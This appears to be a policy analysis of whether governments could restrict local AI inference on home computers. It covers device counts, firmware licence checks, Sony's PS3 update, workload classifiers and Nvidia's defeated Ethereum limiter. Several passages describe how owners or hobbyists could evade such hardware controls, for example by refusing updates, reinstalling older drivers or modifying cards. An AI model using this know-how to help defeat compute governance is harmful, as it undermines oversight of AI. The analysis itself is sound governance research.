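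A 16 GB Mac can't comfortably hold a 15 GB model, because the operating system and other programs share the same memory. By default, macOS lets the graphics unit use about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total. That makes 24 GB the practical minimum, and 32 GB is more comfortable. Apple no longer publishes how many Macs it sells, and it doesn't publish their memory sizes. The cheapest models had 8 GB until late 2024 and mostly 16 GB after that, and Apple charges a lot for extra memory. It seems plausible that 10 to 20% of Macs in use have at least 24 GB, which gives 11 to 26 million Macs.

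This share may be falling even as the number of Macs rises. Mac shipments grew 30% in the second quarter of 2026, which Counterpoint Research's *Apple Global Market Share by Product Segments (by Volume)* attributes to the launch of the low-priced MacBook Neo. At $599, the Neo is unlikely to have much spare memory for running models.

### Other PCs

Some gaming laptops have graphics chips with 16 GB of memory or more, and Peddie's figures exclude them. Following Apple, other manufacturers have also started selling PCs with large unified memory. AMD makes processors for these PCs, and NVIDIA advertises RTX Spark, which it calls "a new class of slim Windows PCs built for local AI". These PCs are too new and expensive to have sold in huge numbers. Together with the gaming laptops, they might add 2 to 6 million devices, though this is the least well-supported number in the estimate.

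Ordinary PCs are far more numerous. A PC with an AMD or Intel processor and 32 GB of memory can hold a 15 GB model and run it without a graphics card. PC makers shipped 76.4 million computers in the last quarter of 2025, including 7.1 million Macs, according to MacRumors' *Mac Shipments Were Flat at the End of 2025* (2026). Over the whole year, Apple's 25.6 million Macs made up about 9% of the market, so other companies must have sold about 260 million PCs. At that rate, they would sell about a billion PCs in four years. If 10 to 15% of those have at least 32 GB of memory, there are 100 to 150 million such machines. Some of them also contain graphics cards already counted.

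Ordinary PCs run these models slowly because their memory is slow. A recent PC with two memory channels can read about 90 GB per second, which limits a 15 GB dense model to 6 tokens per second. An older one reads about 50 GB per second, which limits the same model to about 3. Three tokens per second is slower than most people read, but it would be fine for a job left running overnight.

Mixture-of-experts models make these PCs much more useful. For a model with 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits, the same recent PC has to read only 1.5 GB from memory per token, so it could generate at most 60 tokens per second. In practice it would be a good deal slower, but still usable.

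| Devices | Number in use | Share with enough memory | Capable devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards with 24 GB or more | 200 million cards of all sizes | 2–4% | 4–8 million |
| Graphics cards with 16 GB | 200 million cards of all sizes | 9–13% | 18–26 million |
| Macs with 24 GB or more | 110–130 million with Apple's chips | 10–20% | 11–26 million |
| Gaming laptops and PCs built for local AI | unknown | unknown | 2–6 million |
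| **Total at a comfortable speed** | | | **35–66 million** |
| Ordinary PCs with 32 GB or more (slow) | about 1 billion | 10–15% | 100–150 million, with some overlap |

The total depends heavily on the choice of model. Qwen3-14B takes 7 GB at 4 bits, which barely fits on an 8 GB card. About half of the machines in the Steam survey reported 8 or 16 GB, so more than 100 million cards might qualify, along with most Macs sold since late 2024. Models also keep improving at any given size, so a government that set a threshold at 16 GB today because smaller devices seemed harmless would probably have to lower it within a year or two.

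### How this compares with data centres

Tens of millions of devices have far less combined computing power than data centres. Epoch AI measures the stock of data-centre chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplying by the number of chips (*AI Chip Sales*). The count covers dedicated AI accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and excludes gaming cards.

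By the end of 2025, these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take a while to install, so only about 12 to 16 million were running. The rows of Epoch AI's chip-by-chip table also add up to about 20 million physical chips, but this is a coincidence, since an older chip counts for less than one H100 and a newer one for more.

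The stock is much larger now. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 would have become about 48 million by early December 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, puts about 60 of the largest AI data centres at 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of 44 million. This is only a weak check on the estimate, because the 60 include sites still under construction. About 50 million seems a reasonable figure for chips sold so far, with 40 to 60 million a plausible range. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips typically have error margins of about 1.5 times in either direction, and they don't subtract chips that owners have retired.

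Converting consumer devices to H100-equivalents requires some assumptions. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the RTX 5090, the top gaming card, at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the card should manage about 420 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses a figure of 1,979 trillion for the H100, which makes the 5090 about a fifth as fast. Most of the consumer cards that can run such models are considerably slower than the 5090. If their average speed is a third to a half of the 5090's, then 22 to 34 million cards amount to about 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. Macs add little, because their graphics units are slow at this kind of arithmetic. All the capable consumer devices together come to perhaps 2 to 4 million H100-equivalents, or 3 to 10% of the data-centre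 stock.

This may understate what the home devices can do, because memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when one person uses a model. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. If the capable cards average 600 GB per second and the capable Macs average 250, their combined bandwidth equals that of about 5 to 8 million H100s. Bandwidth in data centres has grown roughly in line with arithmetic speed, at least for Nvidia (a B200 has about two and a half times as much of each as an H100). The home devices have something like 8 to 20% as much bandwidth as data centres.

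But data centres get more out of their bandwidth by serving many users at once, and a home computer sits idle most of the day. Newer data-centre hardware is also better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The share of the world's actual inference that could move to home devices is therefore probably well under a tenth.

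Controls on data centres could therefore reach most of the world's inference. But they are almost no help to a government that wants to stop anyone at all from running a particular 15 GB model, because at least 35 million home devices can each run it.

### Who owns the chips

Ownership of data-centre chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the world's total to Google alone, mostly in chips of Google's own design. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States.

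The owner of a data-centre chip often isn't its user. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), and so do many smaller customers. This makes inference easier to restrict, because the cloud company can cut off a customer without any special feature in the chip.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, or about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch AI figure quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. More than half of that probably came from Huawei, since the Ascend entries in Epoch AI's table for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 1.25 million chips, equivalent to 0.7 million H100s. An American rule could not easily make Huawei change its firmware. These figures exclude smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in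 2024.

That leaves nearly a quarter of the world's stock with everyone else. Some of these owners are well known, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes "a significant minority" of all computing power to other customers that it doesn't break down. If the proportions still hold, even half of that quarter would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, more than all the capable home devices combined on the same measure. Older accelerators are even harder to trace, because Epoch AI's data begins in 2022 and misses chips that data centres bought before then and may since have sold second-hand. These chips add little to total computing power, but many have enough memory for a 15 GB model.

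Home devices have tens of millions of owners, spread across practically every country. Shops sell graphics cards for cash or through ordinary online orders, people resell them when they upgrade, and nobody has to record the new owner. The best public evidence on how much memory these devices have is a voluntary survey of gamers. Apple has the closest thing to a register. It counts 2.5 billion devices, so it must keep some record of those that contact its servers. But that record belongs to Apple, and a Mac that stays offline would eventually drop out of it.

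But there are few manufacturers. Nvidia made 94% of the separate graphics chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025, AMD 5% and Intel 1%, according to Jon Peddie Research figures reproduced by VoxBooster. AMD's share was 15% a year earlier, so it probably has a larger share of the cards in use than of current sales. Apple makes every Mac. A government could reach nearly all the makers of capable home devices by dealing with four American companies, even if it couldn't find the owners of most of those devices.

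## Could a firmware update add a licence check to chips already sold?

A firmware update could probably add a licence check to some data-centre chips, but not to most of the tens of millions of capable devices in private hands. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple could write and sign new firmware for nearly all of those devices, but the owner decides whether to install it, and a computer that already runs a downloaded model will keep running it without any update.

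*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed plan for adding a licence check to existing chips through a firmware update. It reduces the offline licensing described in the RAND and CNAS reports to the simplest version that a manufacturer could release as firmware. The plan was meant to enforce export controls and prevent unapproved training of frontier models, but the check does not depend on what the chip is computing, so it would also block inference.

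### How the licence works

A licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (ticks of the signal that paces a chip's work), the identity of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie uses clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare for signs of tampering.

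After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a stored licence. The licence has to name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, allow a sensible amount of use (not a negative one, for example) and have a signature that matches the regulator's public key.
2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message, asks for a licence and refuses to compute.
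3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number, so that the owner can't use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The regulator's public key is part of the signed firmware file, so the owner can't swap it for another.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. For a chip that runs at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, that is about a week:

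10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

NVIDIA gives one version of the H100 a top clock speed of 1.755 GHz and a base clock speed of 1.125 GHz, so the licence would last between 6.6 and 10.3 days. The chip would not need a connection during that time. If chips are never online, their owner could email the chips' device numbers to the regulator and copy the licences onto the chips.

With a 15 GB model, an H100's memory bandwidth allows up to about 220 tokens per second in a single conversation, or about 130 million tokens over a week-long licence. The licence therefore does little to limit use, but it works as an off switch with a delay of about a week.

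The design suits a chip that runs continuously. A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, so a gaming PC switched off every evening would use up a licence a day. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which a chip can burn once and never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each licence used one, a data-centre chip running nonstop on weekly licences would last almost two years, but the gaming PC would run out in just over three months. Petrie proposes larger licences, but these wouldn't help the gaming PC, which would still lose the remainder every night.

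A chip without enough protected memory could instead request permission from the regulator's server every time it starts. A home graphics card would then work only if its owner had an internet connection and the server was running.

Halting a chip is also more drastic in a home computer. The graphics card in a gaming PC usually runs the display as well, and a Mac's graphics unit is on the same chip as its main processor, so a complete halt could make the whole computer useless. RAND's version, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance, would make the computer almost as useless for games.

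Petrie notes that large companies own most AI chips and can handle the licensing paperwork. A regulator could hardly examine tens of millions of home users one by one, and if it approved them all automatically, the licence would stop nobody in normal times. In an emergency, the regulator could still stop issuing licences, and within a week or so every updated device would stop working, whether it was used for AI or for games.

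### What the chip must already have

A firmware update can't supply everything the design needs. The chip must already have secure boot, rollback protection, and memory that the owner can't easily rewrite, which stores the chip's identity and a record of used licences. Petrie rates these features as highly important, though the chip could do without the record if it requested permission every time it started. Attestation, spare usage meters and protection against physical tampering would be useful but less important.

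Petrie infers that the H100 qualifies from Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip. The brief describes a security component that checks the firmware before the chip can boot, and lists rollback protection among the component's functions. Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires protected memory, so the H100 must have some. This seems right, but Petrie couldn't establish how much of that memory is free for recording licences.

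Other Nvidia documents support the main point. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that these chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The chips have a confidential-computing mode, which hides a customer's data from the server's operator, and the paper includes software rollback among the attacks this mode has to withstand. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers using this mode on H100-generation servers that they can't return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

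Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Petrie can accept that weakness because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and an attack that requires delicate work on each chip is hard to repeat that many times. But someone who wants to run a 15 GB model needs only one chip. Most owners couldn't carry out such an attack themselves, but they might be able to buy a modified card, as people already do with refitted gaming cards.

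Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take about 3 months to develop and a more robust version about 6. In the best case, the firmware could reach new chips and ones already sold within 12 months, and a more secure version built into hardware would follow in 2 to 4 years. The development estimates are rough because the chips' details aren't public, but they seem plausible for the code alone. Petrie thinks the firmware would probably be simpler than the limiter Nvidia introduced in 2021 to discourage cryptocurrency mining, because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

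The 12-month figure is more doubtful. A government would also have to set up a licensing authority in that time, and the chips' owners would have to cooperate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposed a "pause button" for large training runs, still listed offline licensing as something for governments and companies to build. Even if everything went to plan, 12 months is about as long as a new ability takes to spread from the best closed models to models that run at home.

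### Which devices have these features?

Nvidia began to require its signature on some firmware with the Maxwell generation of 2014. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Nvidia engineer Ritger (2014) told outside developers that the set of restricted functions was small but would probably "slowly grow". Courbot, another Nvidia engineer, writes that firmware for some essential parts must carry Nvidia's signature from the GM200 chip onwards. Hobbyists eventually bypassed the signature check on GeForce cards, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*.

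On Ampere cards, such as the RTX 30 series, unchangeable code in the chip verifies the most trusted piece of firmware, which then verifies the rest, according to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation. Hopper chips, such as the H100, and Blackwell chips, such as the RTX 50 series, have a dedicated security processor for this, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* in the same documentation.

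In both designs, the driver supplies the main run-time firmware each time the card starts, and the chip checks that Nvidia signed it. But the owner chooses the driver, and therefore which signed version the card receives. If Nvidia added a licence check to this firmware, the owner could remove it by reinstalling an older driver, unless the card had a rollback counter and the new firmware had advanced it.

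It isn't clear whether GeForce cards have a suitable counter. The Linux kernel document *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images* mentions a "fuse version" in some Nvidia firmware, which the driver uses with the chip's fuses to select the right signature. This would make sense if Nvidia could retire old firmware by burning a fuse, but the document doesn't confirm that. Nvidia is much more open about its automotive chips. Its *Bootloader Ratcheting* describes one-way fuses that protect them against rollback.

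AMD's graphics chips also contain a security processor that validates firmware, as Phoronix's *PSP 14.0 & Other New AMD Graphics IP Enablement Continues For Linux* explains. AMD (2025) has acknowledged flaws in the security processor on Radeon cards. Whether that processor blocks older firmware is undocumented. AMD's main processors, including those with built-in graphics, can report whether they are enforcing this kind of block, called rollback protection, according to Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs driver ccp*. "Not enforcing" is a possible result, so owners can't assume the protection is active. For the MI300X, a data-centre chip, AMD (2026) lists a firmware component called "ROT", presumably short for root of trust, but its release notes contain nothing about rollback.

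The clearest evidence of rollback protection on consumer cards is for Intel's, although Intel sells very few of them. fwupd's *Plugin*, a documentation page for a Linux update tool, shows an anti-rollback version number in the firmware for a recent Intel card. ManKier's *igsc_lib.h* shows that Intel's own update library has an error code for rejecting firmware because of this number.

The table's evidence for Apple comes from CNAS, not from Apple's own documents. CNAS names Apple among the companies whose chips have many of the features licensing would need, but doesn't say which features each company's chips have. Macs probably accept only signed firmware, given what the separate CNAS working paper reports about the Secure Enclave.

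| Device | Accepts only signed firmware | Refuses older firmware | Protected memory for licence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cards from before 2014 | No requirement documented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Nvidia cards from GM200 (2015) to the RTX 20 series, and accelerators of the same age | Yes, for essential parts | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Nvidia RTX 30 series and A100 | Yes | Partial evidence | Undocumented |
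| Nvidia RTX 40 series | Probably, as for RTX 30 | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Nvidia RTX 50 series | Yes | Undocumented for gaming cards | Undocumented |
| Nvidia H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but free space unknown |
| AMD Radeon cards | Yes | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| AMD processors with built-in graphics | Probably | Varies | Undocumented |
| AMD MI300X | Probably | Undocumented | Undocumented |
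| Recent Intel cards | Probably | Yes | Undocumented |
| Apple chips in Macs | Probably | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Nvidia may well have a working counter in every recent GeForce card and see no reason to document it. But a government would need to get the details from the company before writing a rule that depends on the counter.

The table also leaves out the processors in ordinary PCs, and 100 million or more of those PCs have enough memory to run a 15 GB model slowly. If a licence check covered only graphics cards, an owner without a licence could run a mixture-of-experts model on the main processor and still get a usable speed. Preventing this would require licence checks on the main processors in nearly every computer in the world.

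### Why owners could ignore the update

Owners can keep using their chips indefinitely if they don't install the update that adds the licence check. Once the check is installed, a chip will soon become unusable if its owner does nothing. The scheme therefore depends on owners installing the update, and the owners a government would most want to restrict have the strongest reason to refuse.

A gaming PC that runs Qwen3.8 27B, for example, has the model, the application and the driver on its own disk. None of them has to expire, and the owner can keep the PC offline permanently. An owner who refuses the firmware update gives up future driver improvements and security fixes, but a PC that never goes online has little need for the security fixes.

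Manufacturers don't normally force firmware updates on customers. When AMD (2026) published fixes for security flaws in its MI210 and MI250 data-centre chips, it recommended a newer driver and left customers to install it. On Linux, the owner also has to start the multi-step process of replacing the firmware stored on an AMD graphics card, according to the kernel documentation.

Many people would install a licence check without noticing, because their computers update automatically. But even if 95% of owners of capable home devices installed it, about 2 to 3 million devices would still lack it. Their owners could sell them second-hand, probably at a higher price than before.

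A manufacturer could reach more devices by including the check in routine updates and leaving it switched off for a year. By the time it was switched on, most cards would already have the new firmware, and their counters would have advanced. But this works only if customers don't find out what they are installing, and with so many people using the software, someone might discover the check within the year. The updates would also miss offline computers and cards too old to receive new drivers.

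### What could make people install it?

BIS could put effective pressure on large companies to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it from companies that want to keep their "presumption of approval" for buying more chips. The chips could then use attestation to prove that they had the new firmware and could not return to the old version. A cloud company that planned to buy next year's chips would have a strong reason to comply. CNAS suggests starting with chips for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The manufacturer could install the firmware on any of those chips that had not yet shipped.

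Someone who bought a single A100 from a reseller has no such relationship with BIS. Petrie's other suggestion, making the update a condition of the warranty, wouldn't help much either, because many of the older chips that can run these models are out of warranty.

Games are a more promising way to reach private owners. CNAS notes that many multiplayer games already work with a security chip in the PC to prevent cheating. If popular games also required the latest graphics firmware, millions of players would install it within days. On a card with rollback protection, one update would be enough, because the counter would prevent the owner from returning to the old firmware. Without that protection, the owner could install one driver for games and another for AI. Game publishers would also have to agree to turn away paying customers, and people who keep a separate computer for AI wouldn't be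 affected.

New models also create some pressure to update. A new design of model often needs a newer version of the application that runs it, and that version may need a newer driver. But many of these applications are open source, and their developers could keep supporting the last driver released without a licence check. They would have a strong incentive to, since many of their users would want it. Even if nobody did this, models that people had already downloaded would still work.

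A law could require Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple to put the check in all new drivers and system software. Such a law would be fairly easy to enforce because there are few companies to watch. A law requiring owners to install the update would be much harder to enforce, since nobody has a list of the chips' owners or can remotely check which firmware an offline computer is running.

Apple has the strongest position because it also controls many of the services that Mac owners use. It could include a licence check in a macOS update, then require that version for security fixes, new applications from its store and access to its online services. Most Mac owners would probably accept the update. But Mac owners, unlike iPhone owners, can run programs from outside Apple's store, and someone who used an old Mac only for AI could do without Apple's services.

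### Sony's PlayStation 3 update

Sony had similar control over the PlayStation 3 and used it in 2010 to remove a feature. Early versions of the console let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (28 March 2010) announced that a software update on 1 April would remove this "Other OS" feature because of security concerns. The update affected only owners of the older consoles, because the slimmer ones sold since September 2009 didn't have the feature.

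Owners could refuse the update, but they could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, Sony's online service, or play new games and Blu-ray discs that needed the update. Those who installed it would lose access to any files they had stored under the other operating system and not backed up.

The announcement drew 7,437 comments. Many were angry, and several people wrote that they would not buy from Sony again. One commenter planned to keep the old firmware and Linux. Another mentioned a report that Amazon had refunded a buyer £84, about a fifth of the console's price, after the buyer cited European consumer law.

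The comments show who could refuse the update without losing much, but not how many people did refuse it. One commenter pointed out that the US Air Force had linked PlayStation 3 consoles into a cluster for processing radar images. The Air Force didn't need those consoles to play games online, so Sony's penalties would have made little difference to it. Someone who keeps a PC just for running AI models is in much the same position.

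Owners sued Sony in California, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2011. According to Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses 'Other OS' Class-Action Suit Against Sony*, the judge said Sony's decision "may have been questionable" as a way of building customer loyalty, but the owners had not made a legal case against it.

The Ninth Circuit revived part of the case in *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014), an appeal ruling that doesn't set a precedent. The warranty claims failed because Sony hadn't promised that both the network and the other operating system would remain available for the console's ten-year life. Sony had also warned in its terms that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". But the court allowed claims of false advertising and unfair competition to go ahead. The owners argued that they had paid extra for a console that could both run another operating system and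 use the network, and that they couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss because refusing the update would have cut them off from the network.

In June 2016 the owners' lawyers asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to approve a settlement. According to Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3*, Sony would pay $55 to each owner who could prove they had used Linux on the console, and $9 to each owner who had relied on the feature when buying the console or had lost out because of the update. The court gave preliminary approval that September (*In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation*, 2016), but later questioned the lawyers' fees. Techdirt's *Sony Settlement Gives PS3 Owners $9 After Company Made Console Less Useful* pointed out that many owners might struggle to find proof after six years.

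A chip maker that added a licence check could face a much larger bill than Sony did. Paying $55 for each of the 35 to 66 million capable home devices would cost between $1.9 billion and $3.6 billion, although many owners would never claim. Buyers of computers that the manufacturer had advertised for local AI would have an especially good argument that they had paid for the ability to run models. A government order would probably give the company a better defence than Sony had, since the company could argue that the law required the check.

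The owners also accused Sony of breaking the federal computer fraud law, which forbids unauthorised access to other people's computers. That claim failed because the owners had "voluntarily installed" the update. A company that forced a licence check onto the computers of people who had refused it couldn't rely on the same defence.

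## Can a chip limit AI work and leave other work alone?

A newly designed chip could probably slow text generation more than it slows other programs. Nobody has shown that a chip already in a home computer could do this, or that software could reliably recognise AI inference on a machine whose owner wants to hide it. The licence check in Petrie's plan doesn't need to recognise AI inference because it stops all programs, including games. Owners would probably accept a limit much more readily if it affected only AI.

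### Why AI looks like other work

A graphics chip runs a language model as small programs that multiply and add large tables of numbers, and nothing labels those programs as part of a language model. A lot of other software does the same kind of arithmetic. Games multiply matrices to work out where each object appears on the screen, and video editors and scientific simulations use similar operations. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, an announcement from Nvidia, lists weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses people have found for the company's chips.

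Recent chips have special units for multiplying matrices, and games use them as well as AI programs. Limiting these units could therefore affect games. With DLSS, which Wuebbling names as a gaming feature, the card draws each frame at a lower resolution and a neural network fills in the detail. This is AI inference, and it happens dozens of times a second during a game. A rule against inference would need an exception for DLSS and for the photo and video programs that now have similar features.

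A language model can also run without the special units. A 27-billion-parameter model generating 36 tokens per second needs about 2 trillion operations per second, and the ordinary units of a modern gaming card can perform several times that many. The card would take longer to process a long prompt, but it would generate text at nearly the same speed.

Newer chips also mix different kinds of work more closely. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* explains that when a queue held both graphics and general computing tasks, Nvidia's earlier chips had to finish one kind before starting the other. Blackwell chips, such as those in the RTX 50 series, can overlap the two. If such a chip slowed all its work whenever it detected AI, it would also slow any game running at the same time.

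### Recognising AI by its side effects

The monitoring system could look at a program's effects on the chip, such as power use, temperature and memory traffic, instead of the program's instructions. Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95% for this. Ansari says this figure is for identifying AI training on cooperative cloud systems, and warns that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to evade them. Ansari takes the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which cautions that the result may not carry over to frontier models in commercial data centres.

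The 95% from the original experiment shows how well a classifier can tell one kind of AI training from another. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) used records of 3,430 jobs on a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its classifiers used seven readings from the graphics chips to identify which neural network each job involved. According to *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the labelled records, all of these were AI training jobs, so the classifiers never had to tell AI training from other work. Only 361 of the jobs involved language models, and those were BERT and DistilBERT, which people don't normally use to generate text. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether a classifier could tell a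 chatbot from a game.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides much better evidence. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings, one second apart, from each chip's built-in monitoring system across 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, including three consumer ones. Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. But they grouped inference with that other work, because the proposals they had in mind would restrict large training runs and not inference.

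Training is also easier to recognise. After the model processes a batch of text, called the forward pass, the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation. It then updates the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update was especially easy to spot in the electric current that an H200 drew.

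They could also recognise inference. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy in tests on 17 language models and 25 other workloads. This is good evidence that inference has a recognisable pattern, at least when one chip runs a single program in a continuous loop. A home user is more likely to ask a question, read the answer and go back to a game that was open the whole time.

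Even a small error rate would cause trouble for home users. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods that contained no training. An inference detector with the same error rate on games would raise nearly four false alarms per hour of play. Waiting for several alarms in a row before acting would reduce these errors, but it would also let short AI answers through. Rahman and Tajdari describe non-AI work including cryptocurrency mining, 3D rendering and video processing, but they don't mention games.

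The bigger problem is that the owner controls the computer. Rahman and Tajdari say their result holds only if the owner can't tamper with the readings, and current chips don't guarantee that. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes measurements that don't depend on trusted hardware but provide no cryptographic guarantee.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the chip's power cables, so they did not have to rely on the chip's own readings. An inspector could supply the probe, but would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. That is conceivable in a data centre but not in tens of millions of homes.

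Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it raised an alarm at anything else. Over a day of tests, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But when Kimpson left the idle chip out of the recordings of permitted work, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Any new game on a gaming PC might set off the alarm in the same way.

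### Slowing AI without recognising it

A chip could limit AI work without having to recognise it by restricting something that AI depends on more than other programs do. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested this idea at Princeton University by simulating an A100. They mostly restricted the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that all its cores share.

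Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut text generation speed by 80% but barely affected how fast the chip read the prompt. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt reading but barely affected text generation. A chip would therefore need both restrictions to slow both stages. Six other programs, from fields such as scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed much less. When Ma and Forzani instead switched off some of the chip's cores, nearly everything slowed down together.

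This is the most direct evidence that a selective limit is possible, but it comes from a simulation. The other six programs were samples that Nvidia supplies to programmers, and none was a modern game. The simulated chip also generated text for 128 requests at once, as a data-centre chip would. A single conversation depends more on main memory speed, and the part of the calculation that depended most on main memory was affected much less by the slower cache. The restriction might therefore affect a home user less.

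Even with the full 80% cut, a model that normally produces 36 tokens per second would produce about 7, which is around reading speed and adds up to about 600,000 tokens a day. A deeper cut would probably affect other programs more.

These restrictions also need small new circuits, so Nvidia couldn't add them to a chip already sold. The company could lower the clock speeds of existing chips through firmware, but Ma and Forzani did not pursue that option because they considered it less selective.

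### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a precedent for restricting one use of a chip. In 2021, Nvidia tried to make its gaming cards worse at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned Ethereum by having their computers repeat a particular calculation as fast as possible, and they were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any.

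Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before it launched the RTX 3060. Wuebbling wrote that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia also announced a separate range of cards for miners.

Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent users from removing the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. But the company didn't try to restrict cards it had already sold. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports this decision and says that restricting those cards would have been unfair to people who had bought them for mining, and might have led to legal trouble.

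The limiter failed in less than three weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake. In March the company released a test driver for developers that was missing part of the limiter. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it. Cards would go on accepting the driver because Nvidia had signed it and it had no expiry date (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The damage was limited at first because the driver worked only on Windows, while the big mining operations preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks for mining still worked.

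Nvidia's fix was to make RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 incompatible with the faulty driver, but cards already sold could still use it, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Smith guessed that Nvidia had burned one or more fuses in the new chips to make them reject older firmware. If so, at least some RTX 30 cards have the kind of rollback protection that a licence check would need, although Nvidia seems to have used it only before the cards left the factory.

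Nvidia introduced more cards with the limiter that May. Mining software then gradually defeated it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with Ethereum mining at about half speed |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's own test driver removes the limit in some configurations |
| Mid-May 2021 | New RTX 3060 cards start to require a repaired driver |
| Later in 2021 | Mining software reaches about 70% of full speed |
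| May 2022 | Mining software reaches full speed on most of the limited cards |
| Autumn 2022 | Users report that Nvidia's latest driver no longer limits mining |

Lal (2022), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed*, reported the full recovery of mining speed in May 2022, with two exceptions, the 12 GB RTX 3080 and the RTX 3050. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes a successful test on an RTX 3080 Ti but also mentions users whose RTX 3060s were no faster than before.

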